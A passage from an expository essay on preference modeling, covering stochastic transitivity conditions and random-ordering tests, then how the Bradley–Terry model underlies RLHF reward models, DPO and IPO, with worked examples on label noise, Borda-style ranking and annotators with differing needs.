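| Triangle inequality | At least p(a,b) + p(b,c) − 1 | 80% or more | 33% or more | All random-ordering models |

The product rule implies strong transitivity, which implies moderate transitivity. Moderate transitivity implies both weak transitivity and the triangle inequality, neither of which implies the other. When the two known frequencies are equal, the triangle inequality is the stricter condition above 75 percent, and weak transitivity is stricter below it. So people whose choices are fairly reliable are more likely to violate the triangle inequality, while people whose choices are close to even are more likely to violate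 weak transitivity.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, compared how much each condition rules out. With three options, the three choice frequencies define a point in a cube. Weak transitivity leaves 75 percent of the cube, the triangle inequality leaves 67 percent, and the two together leave 62.5 percent. So one in six of the patterns that weak transitivity allows break the triangle inequality, and one in six of the patterns that break weak transitivity satisfy the triangle inequality. With five options, weak transitivity leaves 12 percent of the possibilities and the triangle inequality 5 percent. The 2011 paper calls the triangle inequality more restrictive in this sense. Volume is a crude measure, though, because people's choices aren't spread evenly over the cube.

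Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that Bob's advisor is the only one whose rationality is in question. This conclusion depends on their assumption that all the variation in choices comes from changing preferences and none from mistakes. Suppose Bob's advisor always prefers A to B to C, but picks the wrong place in 10 percent of choices between A and B, 10 percent between B and C, and 30 percent between A and C, perhaps because A and C are hard to compare. His choices would then match the observed frequencies exactly, even though his preferences are transitive.

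*Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) uses a model of this kind, with a separate error rate for each comparison, as do Birnbaum and Schmidt. If everyone had one fixed preference and occasionally made mistakes, Jim's advisor would be the puzzling one, because whatever ranking we attributed to her, she would have to choose against it two thirds of the time on at least one pair. Regenwetter and colleagues find even an error rate approaching one half unsatisfying. Both conditions test transitivity only together with an assumption about why choices vary, which matters a good deal in experiments that look for real cycles.

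Choices can also satisfy every condition in the table when nobody has transitive preferences. Birnbaum and Gutierrez warn that many people may be intransitive while their combined frequencies satisfy both weak transitivity and the triangle inequality. The simplest case is a group in which half the annotators always choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and the other half always choose the reverse. Every pair splits evenly, so even the product rule holds, and a Bradley–Terry model with three equal scores fits perfectly. We can detect the cycles only by keeping each annotator's three answers together. Doing this would also have shown that Jim's advisor was not intransitive, because she would have given three consistent answers if Jim had offered her all three pairs on the same Monday.

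### A cycle from independent errors

The utilities in Jim's example are not independent, because an advisor who is close to one place is likely to be far from another. But independent utilities can also produce a majority cycle, as in the following example, which is based on a set of unusual dice. Suppose an annotator's impression of reply A is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, her impression of reply B is equally likely to be 1, 6 or 8, and her impression of reply C is equally likely to be 3, 5 or 7. Each time she compares two replies, she forms a fresh impression of each and picks the reply with the higher number.

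There are nine equally likely combinations for each pair:

- A beats B in five: 9 beats all three of B's values, and 2 and 4 each beat 1.
- B beats C in five: 8 beats all three of C's values, and 6 beats 3 and 5.
- C beats A in five: 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4, and 3 beats 2.

She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each about 56 percent of the time. Every reply averages 5, so one could describe her impression of each as a fixed utility of 5 plus an independent error that averages zero. The cycle is possible because the errors come from different distributions. Her impression of A is usually below its average and occasionally far above it, while her impressions of C are spread evenly around 5. Unequal spreads alone are not enough, since normal errors with unequal spreads satisfy weak transitivity.

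*On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) discusses how strong such cycles can get. With independent utilities, the three majorities in a cycle can't all exceed (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62 percent. Random orderings in general allow all three to reach 67 percent, as they do in the example of Jim's advisor.

Rubinstein and Segal also calculate how often someone who compares each pair once, with fresh impressions or a fresh ranking each time, would produce a cycle in either direction. The probability is at most 8/27, or about 30 percent, for independent utilities, and at most one third for random orderings. Tossing a fair coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time. They infer that a low number of cycles doesn't show that people have fixed transitive preferences and make occasional mistakes, because people who have no fixed preferences and go by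 whatever impression comes to mind would also produce fairly few cycles.

The dice also show that only some random utility models satisfy stochastic transitivity, although the property is commonly attributed to all of them. *Identifying non transitive preferences*, for example, uses the term for models that add noise to an underlying utility, and states that these cannot violate weak stochastic transitivity if the noise in each comparison is symmetric. The difference between two errors is symmetric if they are independent and identically distributed, or if they are jointly normal, but the differences between the dice are not symmetric.

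Models with independent and identically distributed errors, such as Bradley–Terry and Case V, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Random utility models in the broad sense needn't satisfy even weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues remark that "random utility" is a little odd as a name for the narrow models, because their utilities are fixed and only the noise is random.

### Regularity and the full test for random orderings

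In the broad class, random utilities and random rankings allow the same choice patterns. Saito (2019) proves this briefly in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*. Each draw of the utilities ranks the options, and ties have zero probability, so a distribution over utilities produces a distribution over rankings. Conversely, numbering the options from worst to best turns any ranking into utilities.

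Larger menus provide further tests. If S is a menu that contains x, and T is a larger menu that contains everything in S, then regularity requires

P_S(x) ≥ P_T(x)

Regularity means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there. Every random-ordering model implies this, provided the distribution over rankings stays the same when the menu changes. If a ranking puts x first in menu T, it also puts x first in any subset S of T that contains x. Luce's choice axiom implies regularity too, since each new option adds to the total value by which v(x) is divided.

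Regularity also limits pairwise choices. Suppose Bob offers his advisor all three places at once. The advisor chose A over C 70 percent of the time, so under regularity he can choose A from the three at most 70 percent of the time. He chose B over A 10 percent of the time and C over B 10 percent of the time, so B and C can have at most 10 percent each. These limits add up to 90 percent, but he has to choose something every time, so his choices from the three must break regularity. The same happens whenever pairwise choices break the triangle inequality.

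*Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak, 1959) gives conditions that the choice probabilities from every menu must satisfy if they come from random orderings. Regularity is enough to guarantee that some distribution over rankings fits when there are three options, but not when there are four. Suppose an annotator chooses A over B 50 percent of the time. She chooses A 40 percent of the time when the menu also includes C, 40 percent when it includes D instead of C, and 20 percent when all four are available. A's share falls each time the menu grows, so these figures satisfy regularity.

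But no distribution over rankings can produce them. A is above B in 50 percent of her rankings. Adding C lowers A's share from 50 to 40 percent, so A is above B but below C in 10 percent of her rankings. A is also above B but below D in 10 percent, and these two groups may overlap. So at most 20 percent of her rankings have A above B and below at least one of C and D. This means A is above B, C and D in at least 30 percent of her rankings, but she chooses A from all four only 20 percent of the time.

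Block and Marschak's general condition does this bookkeeping for every menu. For a menu D and an option x in it, their polynomial is

K(D,x) = the sum of (−1)^m · P_E(x) over every menu E that contains D, where m is the number of options E adds to D

In the example, K is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2, or −0.1. If the choices come from random orderings, K(D,x) is the probability that x ranks below everything outside D and above everything else in D. A probability can't be negative, so none of the polynomials can be. When D leaves out only one option, this condition reduces to regularity.

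Block and Marschak proved that every random-ordering model satisfies these inequalities. Falmagne (1978), in *A representation theorem for finite random scale systems*, proved the converse, that if none of the polynomials is negative, some distribution over rankings produces exactly the observed probabilities. The broad class therefore allows exactly the choice probabilities that satisfy the inequalities. According to Saito, the economists Barberá and Pattanaik independently obtained the same result in 1986, and McFadden and Richter found a different characterization in the 1970s but published it only in 1990.

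The full test soon becomes unwieldy. It has one polynomial for every option in every menu, which makes 32 for four options and 5,120 for ten. McClellon notes that the complete set of inequalities is hard to interpret for all but the smallest sets of options. Regenwetter and colleagues explain that when the data cover only pairs, the triangle inequalities are a complete test for up to five options, along with the requirement that the two probabilities in each pair add up to 1. But a complete test for pairs needs 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven, and at least 488 million for eight.

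Even a perfect fit may leave the rankings unknown. If an annotator splits evenly on every pair, all rankings might be equally likely, or she might alternate between one ranking and its reverse. A fit also doesn't show that the variation is noise around a true ranking, because the model doesn't single out any ranking as the true one. Jim's advisor passes Falmagne's test if she chooses the nearest place from every menu, but it would be a mistake to ask which place she *really* prefers.

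Independent-noise models are a special case of random-ordering models, so they also rule out any choice pattern that random-ordering models rule out. The final table shows which of the annotator's four kinds of inconsistency each class allows. An intransitive cycle here means a cycle in the choice probabilities, since either class can produce a cycle by chance in a single round of answers. For wording and order effects, a reply counts as the same option however the software presents it.

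| Kind of inconsistency | Independent-noise models | Random-ordering models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance reversal | Possible, and more common when two utilities are close | Possible whenever the rankings disagree about the pair |
| Intransitive cycle | Impossible, however small the majorities | Possible if the three frequencies around the cycle add up to 2 or less. The annotator's firm cycle about the deposit adds up to 3, so it is impossible |
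| Menu effect | A new option can take choices from the others, but can't reverse which of two options she chooses more often. With Gumbel errors, the ratio between them can't change at all | A new option can reverse which of two options she chooses more often, but can't raise the share of either |
| Effect of wording or order | Impossible, because the frequency for a pair must be the same in every presentation. If an analyst pools the presentations, the effect can look like chance reversals | Impossible unless the presentation changes the distribution over rankings, and the model doesn't describe how it would. Pooling can hide the effect here too |

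## How reward models took over the error term

Bradley–Terry entered AI training through video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train software to do things that people recognize easily but struggle to specify, such as a backflip. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and either chose the clip with the better behavior, called the two equally good, or declined to compare them. A network assigned a reward to every step of a clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned the two clips' total rewards into a probability that a person would prefer the first. A simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour.

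Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores. They likened the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other. But they didn't use the Bradley–Terry formula unchanged. In that formula, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap grows, whereas they thought raters slip at a constant rate however obvious the answer is. They therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which gives

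p = 0.9 · σ(r₁ − r₂) + 0.05

Here r₁ and r₂ are the clips' total rewards and σ is the logistic function. The predicted preference can never exceed 95 percent.

This assumption changes the estimated rewards. If people choose one clip over another 90 percent of the time, plain Bradley–Terry gives a reward gap of 2.20. If the model also allows for random answers, some of the contrary choices count as inattention, and the gap rises to 2.83. The 90 percent figure alone isn't enough to determine which gap is right.

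### The loss and the rankings

Engineers fit a reward model in the same way that Bradley fitted his taste tests, by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Let r(x,y) be the score for reply y to prompt x, and let y_w and y_l be the replies that the annotator chose and rejected. Under Bradley–Terry, her choice had a probability of σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)). If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Reversing the sign and averaging then gives a quantity to minimize:

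loss = − average of log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) )

During training, each comparison pushes the chosen reply's score up and the rejected reply's score down. The strength of the push is 1 − σ(gap), the probability the model assigned to the opposite choice, so an unexpected choice moves the scores more than an expected one. Suppose the annotator chooses the stale-bread reply with the storage tip seven times in ten. The pushes balance when 0.7 × (1 − σ) equals 0.3 × σ, which gives σ = 0.7 and a gap of about 0.85.

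OpenAI used this loss to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that was better at following instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors as labelers. To collect comparisons faster, they had each labeler rank four to nine replies at once, then split every ranking into pairs, giving 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, learning quirks of its training data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a ranking together. Labelers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

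Pairs from a ranking are not independent, although the loss treats them as independent. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, her preference for A over C follows. Ranking also hides cycles. The annotator's cycle about the deposit would never have reached the reward model, because she would have had to put the three replies in some order.

### What the comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every reply about stale bread and subtracting 3 from every reply about the deposit would not change any predicted choice. So a score of 4 for a bread reply and 2 for a deposit reply doesn't mean the bread reply is better. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that replies written by their labelers averaged zero.

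Shifts of this kind do little harm during training. The usual procedure rewards the policy for high scores and penalizes it for drifting from a reference model, typically the chatbot as it was before this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged.

The unit of reward causes more trouble. Suppose the annotator's choices follow σ((u₁ − u₂)/s), where u₁ and u₂ are her utilities for the two replies and s measures the spread of her errors. Doubling both the utilities and s leaves every choice probability unchanged, so her choices determine only the size of the utility gaps relative to s. The standard loss sets s to 1. If a second annotator cares just as much about the replies but makes errors with twice the spread, her fitted reward gaps are half as large.

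The size of the gaps matters because the best policy under the usual penalty is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives reply y to prompt x, π_ref is the same for the reference model, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two replies and β is 0.5. If the careful annotator prefers one of them 90 percent of the time, the trained chatbot favors it by 81 to 1. The careless annotator, with the same utilities, prefers it 75 percent of the time, and the chatbot favors it by only 9 to 1.

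A developer whose annotators are all equally careless can compensate by lowering β. But no single value of β helps if, as in the earlier example, the annotators are reliable about spelling and unreliable about medical advice. The chatbot will then move further from the reference model on spelling than on medical advice, even if that matters far more.

### One label per pair

Bradley's tasters compared versions 1 and 2 of the product 140 times, so he could see directly how often they disagreed. Reward-model datasets rarely allow this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the typical case, in which each reply appears in only one comparison, so N replies yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each reply would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Chatbot leaderboards are much closer to the original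 taste tests. In one that the paper mentions, people made 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models.

Reward models get around the shortage of repeated comparisons by applying what they learn from some replies to similar ones. The network computes each score from an embedding, a list of numbers representing the prompt and reply, so similar replies tend to get similar scores. Statisticians used a simpler version of this idea in the 1970s, when they calculated scores from measured features of the options. With a reward model, the annotator doesn't have to compare the stale-bread replies a hundred times. If the dataset contains a thousand pairs of similar replies in which only one has a practical tip, and annotators prefer the one with the tip in 700 of them, the network can learn a score gap of about 0.85.

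The other 300 answers are not all errors in the psychologist's sense. Some may be slips, but in others the tip may have been wrong or irrelevant, and some annotators may dislike tips. A psychologist who repeats a comparison keeps the two options the same, but a network averages over differences that its embedding doesn't capture. A better network could detect the bad tips and predict those answers correctly, which would shrink the apparent error without making the annotators any more consistent.

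Researchers also disagree about what the error is. Christiano and colleagues had in mind raters who make mistakes. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) treat the probability as reflecting which person happens to answer. Sun and colleagues combine a true utility for each reply with a bias for each annotator, and assume that together these fully determine the annotator's answer. If the biases are independent and Gumbel-distributed, Bradley–Terry follows by the derivation given earlier. Read literally, this account implies that an annotator never reverses her own answer, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that randomness in the comparison itself can also produce the same formula.

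A Bradley–Terry network provably recovers differences in true reward, given enough comparisons and some technical conditions. The proof assumes that a true reward exists and that it varies smoothly with the embedding. It therefore justifies the method for people who already interpret the error term as noise, but gives no independent reason to interpret it that way.

InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6 percent of the time. If they answered independently, they must have departed from the majority view at least 16 percent of the time on average. These departures could reflect slips, differences in taste or both. At least some of what the reward models learned was shared across labelers. Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6 percent of the choices in the unseen group, compared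 with 72.4 percent for labelers whose choices they had trained on.

### Removing the separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

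The last term is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Substituting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

loss = − average of log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

In DPO, a reply's implicit reward depends on how much more likely the chatbot has become to write it. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and it did at least as well as the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with. It is also much simpler to run. But DPO keeps the assumption about error, because its loss still comes from the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

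### When every answer agrees

When raters all prefer the same one of two options, the best-fitting reward gap between the options is infinite, because a wider gap always makes the data more probable. The same would have been true in Bradley's taste tests. Christiano's assumption that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time doesn't solve this. It caps the predicted probability of a preference at 95 percent, but that probability still rises toward the cap as the gap widens.

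Azar and colleagues showed that an infinite gap makes the policy give the rejected reply a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the penalty for drifting from the reference model has no effect. The labels can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80 percent of people prefer a reply, it has a 51 percent chance of winning all of its first three comparisons, and if each pair is labeled only once, every pair looks unanimous.

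In ordinary RLHF, the reward model usually fits the labels imperfectly, which keeps the gaps between its scores finite. It has to give similar replies similar scores, and engineers also restrain it deliberately, as Christiano and colleagues did by penalizing large weights in the network. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by dropping the reward model. However, their argument assumes that the probability of each reply can vary independently, whereas training a language model on one reply also changes the probabilities of others. Engineers can also stop training early. In practice, then, DPO need not produce infinite gaps, although its loss pushes toward them.

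Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the choice probability itself in place of its log-odds. The policy aims to maximize how often people would prefer its replies to those of a comparison policy, minus a penalty of strength τ for drifting from the reference model. A probability can't exceed 1, so even unanimous agreement has a limited effect. The loss becomes

loss = average of ( h − 1/(2τ) )²

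where h is the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO loss. The table shows the best policy under each method when there are only two replies, the reference model is equally likely to write either, and the penalty has a strength of 1.

| How often people prefer reply A | How often a DPO-trained chatbot writes A | How often an IPO-trained chatbot writes A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
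| 70% | 70% | 55% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 62% |
| 100% | 100% | 62% |

A weaker penalty would raise both sets of figures, but under IPO the chatbot would still sometimes write the other reply. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports a synthetic experiment in which DPO could overfit and IPO avoided the problem.

IPO doesn't need Bradley–Terry to be true. It relies on how often each reply would win against the comparison policy, and this win rate exists whether or not anyone has a fixed utility. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for setting the same target gap for every labeled pair, which exaggerates small differences in quality and understates large ones.

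### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues doubt that reward models need Bradley–Terry probabilities. If a developer generates many replies and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters. Changing scores of 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 10 would leave the same reply on top. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks replies as the true reward would. They assume that annotators are more likely to choose the better reply when the difference in reward is larger. Under this assumption, they show that a model that predicts the annotators' choices accurately enough will usually get the true order right.

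A Bradley–Terry model can do this, but so can an ordinary classifier. The classifier takes one reply at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, without using the competing reply as input. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reply's score.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 experimental runs. They used three open language models, a fine-tuned version of each, and two datasets from the AI company Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models served as simulated annotators and gave wrong answers about 5 to 38 percent of the time. Each newly trained reward model picked the reply it rated highest out of 500, and the simulated annotator's own reward function scored that reply.

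The classifiers did better overall, even though the simulated errors followed the logistic curve that Bradley–Terry assumes. Their performance also fell less as the labels got worse, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with the majority more than 10 percent of the time, so if those disagreements count as errors, the classifiers may suit ordinary human data better. However, every simulated annotator had a true reward function, so the experiments can't show how either method would handle real cycles in preferences.

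The argument from order also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift, because the best policy depends on the spacing of the scores. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write any of three replies and β is 1. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the trained chatbot writes the best reply 67 percent of the time. With scores of 0, 1 and 10, it almost always writes the best reply. Sun and colleagues tested only the best-of-500 method, partly because reinforcement learning would have required a separate training run for each of their thousands of setups.

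They also tried comparing replies to different prompts, which produced better reward models, especially when the replies to each prompt were very similar. Such comparisons would help to put all the scores on one scale, which comparisons within a prompt can't do. But the annotators were simulated, so they could score any reply to any question. A person might have no idea whether a good answer about stale bread is better than a good answer about a deposit.

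### Bradley–Terry in 2025 and 2026

Recent research still commonly starts from Bradley–Terry. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used it for a family of reward models in 2025. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes both DPO and RLHF pipelines as relying on preference models of this kind. These papers are evidence of research practice and don't establish which losses the largest AI companies use for their current chatbots.

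SimPO, one of the newer methods compared in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, keeps Bradley–Terry but drops the reference model. It scores a reply by the average log-probability of its tokens (the small pieces of text a chatbot writes one at a time) and requires the chosen reply to outscore the rejected one by a set margin. Other methods, such as IPO and KTO in the same survey, replace the preference model. KTO learns from replies that people have marked individually as good or bad, so it needs no comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, described earlier, gives each reply a distribution of scores.

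The survey also classes GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, as a Bradley–Terry method, but this is true only when its reward comes from a Bradley–Terry model. GRPO can use other rewards, such as the output of a program that checks answers to math problems. In that case, training doesn't involve fitting human comparisons and needs no assumption about annotators' errors.

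## Chance reversals and mixed annotators: what averaging recovers

Errors that have nothing to do with the replies are the easiest kind of inconsistency for the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose an annotator who is paying attention chooses reply A over reply B 90 percent of the time, but she answers one question in five by tossing a coin. Half of the tosses favor A, so the rate at which she chooses A becomes

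0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82

The fitted score gap is the log-odds of this rate, so it falls from 2.20 to 1.52, but A still scores higher. The main drawback is that the developer needs more data. If the two replies were nearly equal in quality, the developer would need about 56 percent more comparisons to be equally confident about which is better.

Random answers shrink wide reward gaps more than narrow ones. If 20 percent of answers are random, a 60 percent preference becomes 58 percent and its inferred gap falls from 0.41 to 0.32, while a 99 percent preference becomes 89 percent and its gap falls from 4.60 to 2.11. Christiano and colleagues correct for this by including random answers in their model, which works provided the developer guesses the rate correctly.

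The order of the replies survives if the annotator answers at random equally often for every pair and her errors are not common enough to outweigh her preferences. Reversing an answer does twice as much damage as choosing at random, because half of random choices are right anyway. If a fraction f of her answers are reversed, the gap between her choice rate and 50% shrinks to 1 − 2f of its original size. At f = 0.5 her answers carry no information about her preferences, and above 0.5 the learned ranking is reversed.

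### Reversing labels on purpose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how much error of this kind a reward model tolerates. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected replies in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of 160,800 training comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu then trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion) with the Bradley–Terry loss. The 8,552 test comparisons kept their original labels.

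The average score gap between chosen and rejected replies halved when 16.3 percent of labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6 percent for Gemma. Accuracy, meaning how often the network scored the chosen reply higher, changed much less. DeBERTa lost 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20 percent and 4.5 with 30 percent. With 50 percent reversed it lost 17.4 points, which left it guessing. Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged, which is fair for the lowest rates, but at 30 percent DeBERTa had lost about a quarter of its lead over guessing.

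The coin-toss arithmetic predicts this pattern because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. It also predicts that the gap for a pair with a true rate of 90 percent halves when about 19 percent of labels are reversed, and that the gap for any pair halves by the time 25 percent are reversed. DeBERTa's gaps fit this prediction but Gemma's don't, so Gemma's must reflect something besides the frequencies in its training labels. Wu suggests that larger networks may be more robust to bad labels.

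These rates add to any errors already in the dataset. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators only about 63 percent of the time, from which Wu infers 10 to 15 percent existing noise. That estimate looks low, because if the two groups were equally reliable and erred independently, each would have to be wrong about 25 percent of the time to agree so rarely.

In a further test, Wu chose which 30 percent of the labels to reverse. Reversing the pairs with the widest score gaps left the signal largely intact, while reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. With the closest pairs reversed, DeBERTa disagreed with the version trained on clean labels on 40 percent of test pairs, compared with 20 percent when the same number of labels were reversed at random. Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply most of what a reward model learns. This is incomplete, because under the Bradley–Terry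 loss a reversed label on an obvious pair changes the scores more than one on a close pair.

Annotators' real mistakes also tend to fall on close pairs, so this result is worrying, but it overstates the effect of ordinary carelessness. Wu reversed every label in the selected group, which violates both conditions, whereas a careless annotator gets only some close pairs wrong.

The networks trained on 50 percent reversed labels had no information about quality, but they still tended to give longer replies higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Wu also had each network pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and used a cleanly trained network to judge the picks. Picking with the 50 percent network was no better than picking at random. The scores it gave its picks still rose as the number of replies increased, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen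 steady improvement.

### Why the fit counts wins

The discussion so far has covered only two replies at a time. With three or more, each reply's score has to fit all of its comparisons at once, and the Bradley–Terry loss determines the compromise when those comparisons conflict.

Consider one reply, k, and suppose it won w(k,j) of its n(k,j) comparisons with reply j. As described earlier, every win over j pushes k's score up with a strength of 1 − σ(r_k − r_j), and every loss pushes it down with a strength of σ(r_k − r_j). At the best fit these pushes cancel:

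the sum over j of [ w(k,j) · (1 − σ(r_k − r_j)) − (n(k,j) − w(k,j)) · σ(r_k − r_j) ] = 0

Multiplying out the brackets removes the terms that contain both w and σ, which leaves

the sum over j of w(k,j) = the sum over j of n(k,j) · σ(r_k − r_j)

Bradley's fitted worths met this condition in the taste test, with actual wins (on the left) equal to predicted wins (on the right). *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits this result to Stephen Fienberg, who published it in 1979. Only the totals have to match, so the model can be wrong about every pair as long as its errors cancel for each reply.

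If every pair was compared equally often and A won more comparisons than B, A must have the higher score. Otherwise, the model would predict that A does no better than B against every other reply and wins at most half of its comparisons with B. A's predicted number of wins would then be no larger than B's, which contradicts the equation.

So the scores rank the replies by their average win rate against the others. This is the Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that reward learning ranks replies this way whatever makes the annotators inconsistent.

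If annotators' error rates depend on which replies they compare, the fitted scores can put the wrong reply first. Suppose the true rates are 60 percent for A over B, 90 percent for B over C and 93 percent for A over C. These satisfy the Bradley–Terry product rule, and A is best. But A and C are both very long, so annotators mostly guess between them and choose A only 55 percent of the time. A's two win rates now add up to 1.15 and B's to 1.30, so B gets the highest score. The majority still picks the better reply in every pair, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct the scores.

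The Borda result requires balanced comparisons and a score for each reply that can be adjusted independently of the others. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), a paper about chatbot leaderboards, repeats the proof and warns that the result may fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. Reward models don't fully meet the second requirement, because a network gives similar replies similar scores.

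Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from treating different replies as the same, and the other from pooled preferences that no single score per reply can reproduce. A more detailed embedding reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it exposes disagreements that a cruder embedding averages away. In their experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, the total of the two was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size.

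### Annotators who want different things

A common way to handle disagreement is to treat some annotators as less reliable than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models in which all annotators share one underlying reward, with a parameter for how closely each annotator's choices follow it. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate each annotator's reliability, infer a true label for each pair, and give more weight to pairs on which annotators agree. This makes sense if annotators disagree because some are careless, but if they disagree because their needs differ, there is no single true label to infer, and the method treats the minority's answers as mistakes.

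Suppose two replies contain the same recipe, but B adds allergy warnings. For 60 percent of annotators the warnings are a little tiresome, so A's utility is 1 unit higher. The other 40 percent cook for someone with an allergy, and for them B's utility is 5 units higher. Everyone always chooses the reply she prefers. A therefore wins 60 percent of the comparisons, and the fit puts A ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. But average utility favors B by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1, or 1.4 units. (This assumes that a unit means the same for everyone, which the choices can't confirm.)

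The fit would rank B first if the annotators made more mistakes. Suppose each annotator follows her own Bradley–Terry model. The first group then chooses A only 73 percent of the time, because its preference is weak, while the second group chooses A less than 1 percent of the time. A wins 44 percent of comparisons overall, so B gets the higher score. The errors carry information about the strength of preferences, because people choose less reliably when they care less. But the errors become less informative as preferences get stronger. If all the utility gaps were three times as large, the first group would choose A 95 percent of the time, A would win 57 percent overall, and the fit would rank A first again.

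Siththaranjan and colleagues call whatever affects an annotator's answer but is missing from the training data *hidden context*. In the recipe example, the hidden context is whether the annotator cooks for someone with an allergy. Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly and badly hurts the ones who need the money. Hidden context can also be the day of the week, the instructions an annotator received, or an ordinary error of judgment.

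Mixing annotators is harmless in some cases. Each reply's utility can be written as its average over all contexts plus a remainder that depends on the context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted model ranks replies by average utility if the remainders are independent draws from the same distribution for every reply and a mild technical condition holds. This is the independent-noise model with differences between people in place of errors. The allergy warnings violate the same-distribution condition because annotators differ far more about the value of the warnings than about the recipe itself.

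One might expect trouble only when the majority prefers the reply with the lower average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues found an example where the majorities and the averages agree and the fit still gets the order wrong:

| Reply | Utility | Average utility | Win rates against the other two | Sum of win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of annotators, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 1.2 |
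| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 1.3 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 0.5 |

A has the highest average utility and beats both B and C, but B gets the highest score because it beats C so often. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 46 percent of the time, although annotators choose A over B 60 percent of the time.

The annotators who like A best could make A rank first by lying. If they all claimed to prefer C to B, B's win rate against C would fall from 90 to 30 percent. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting.

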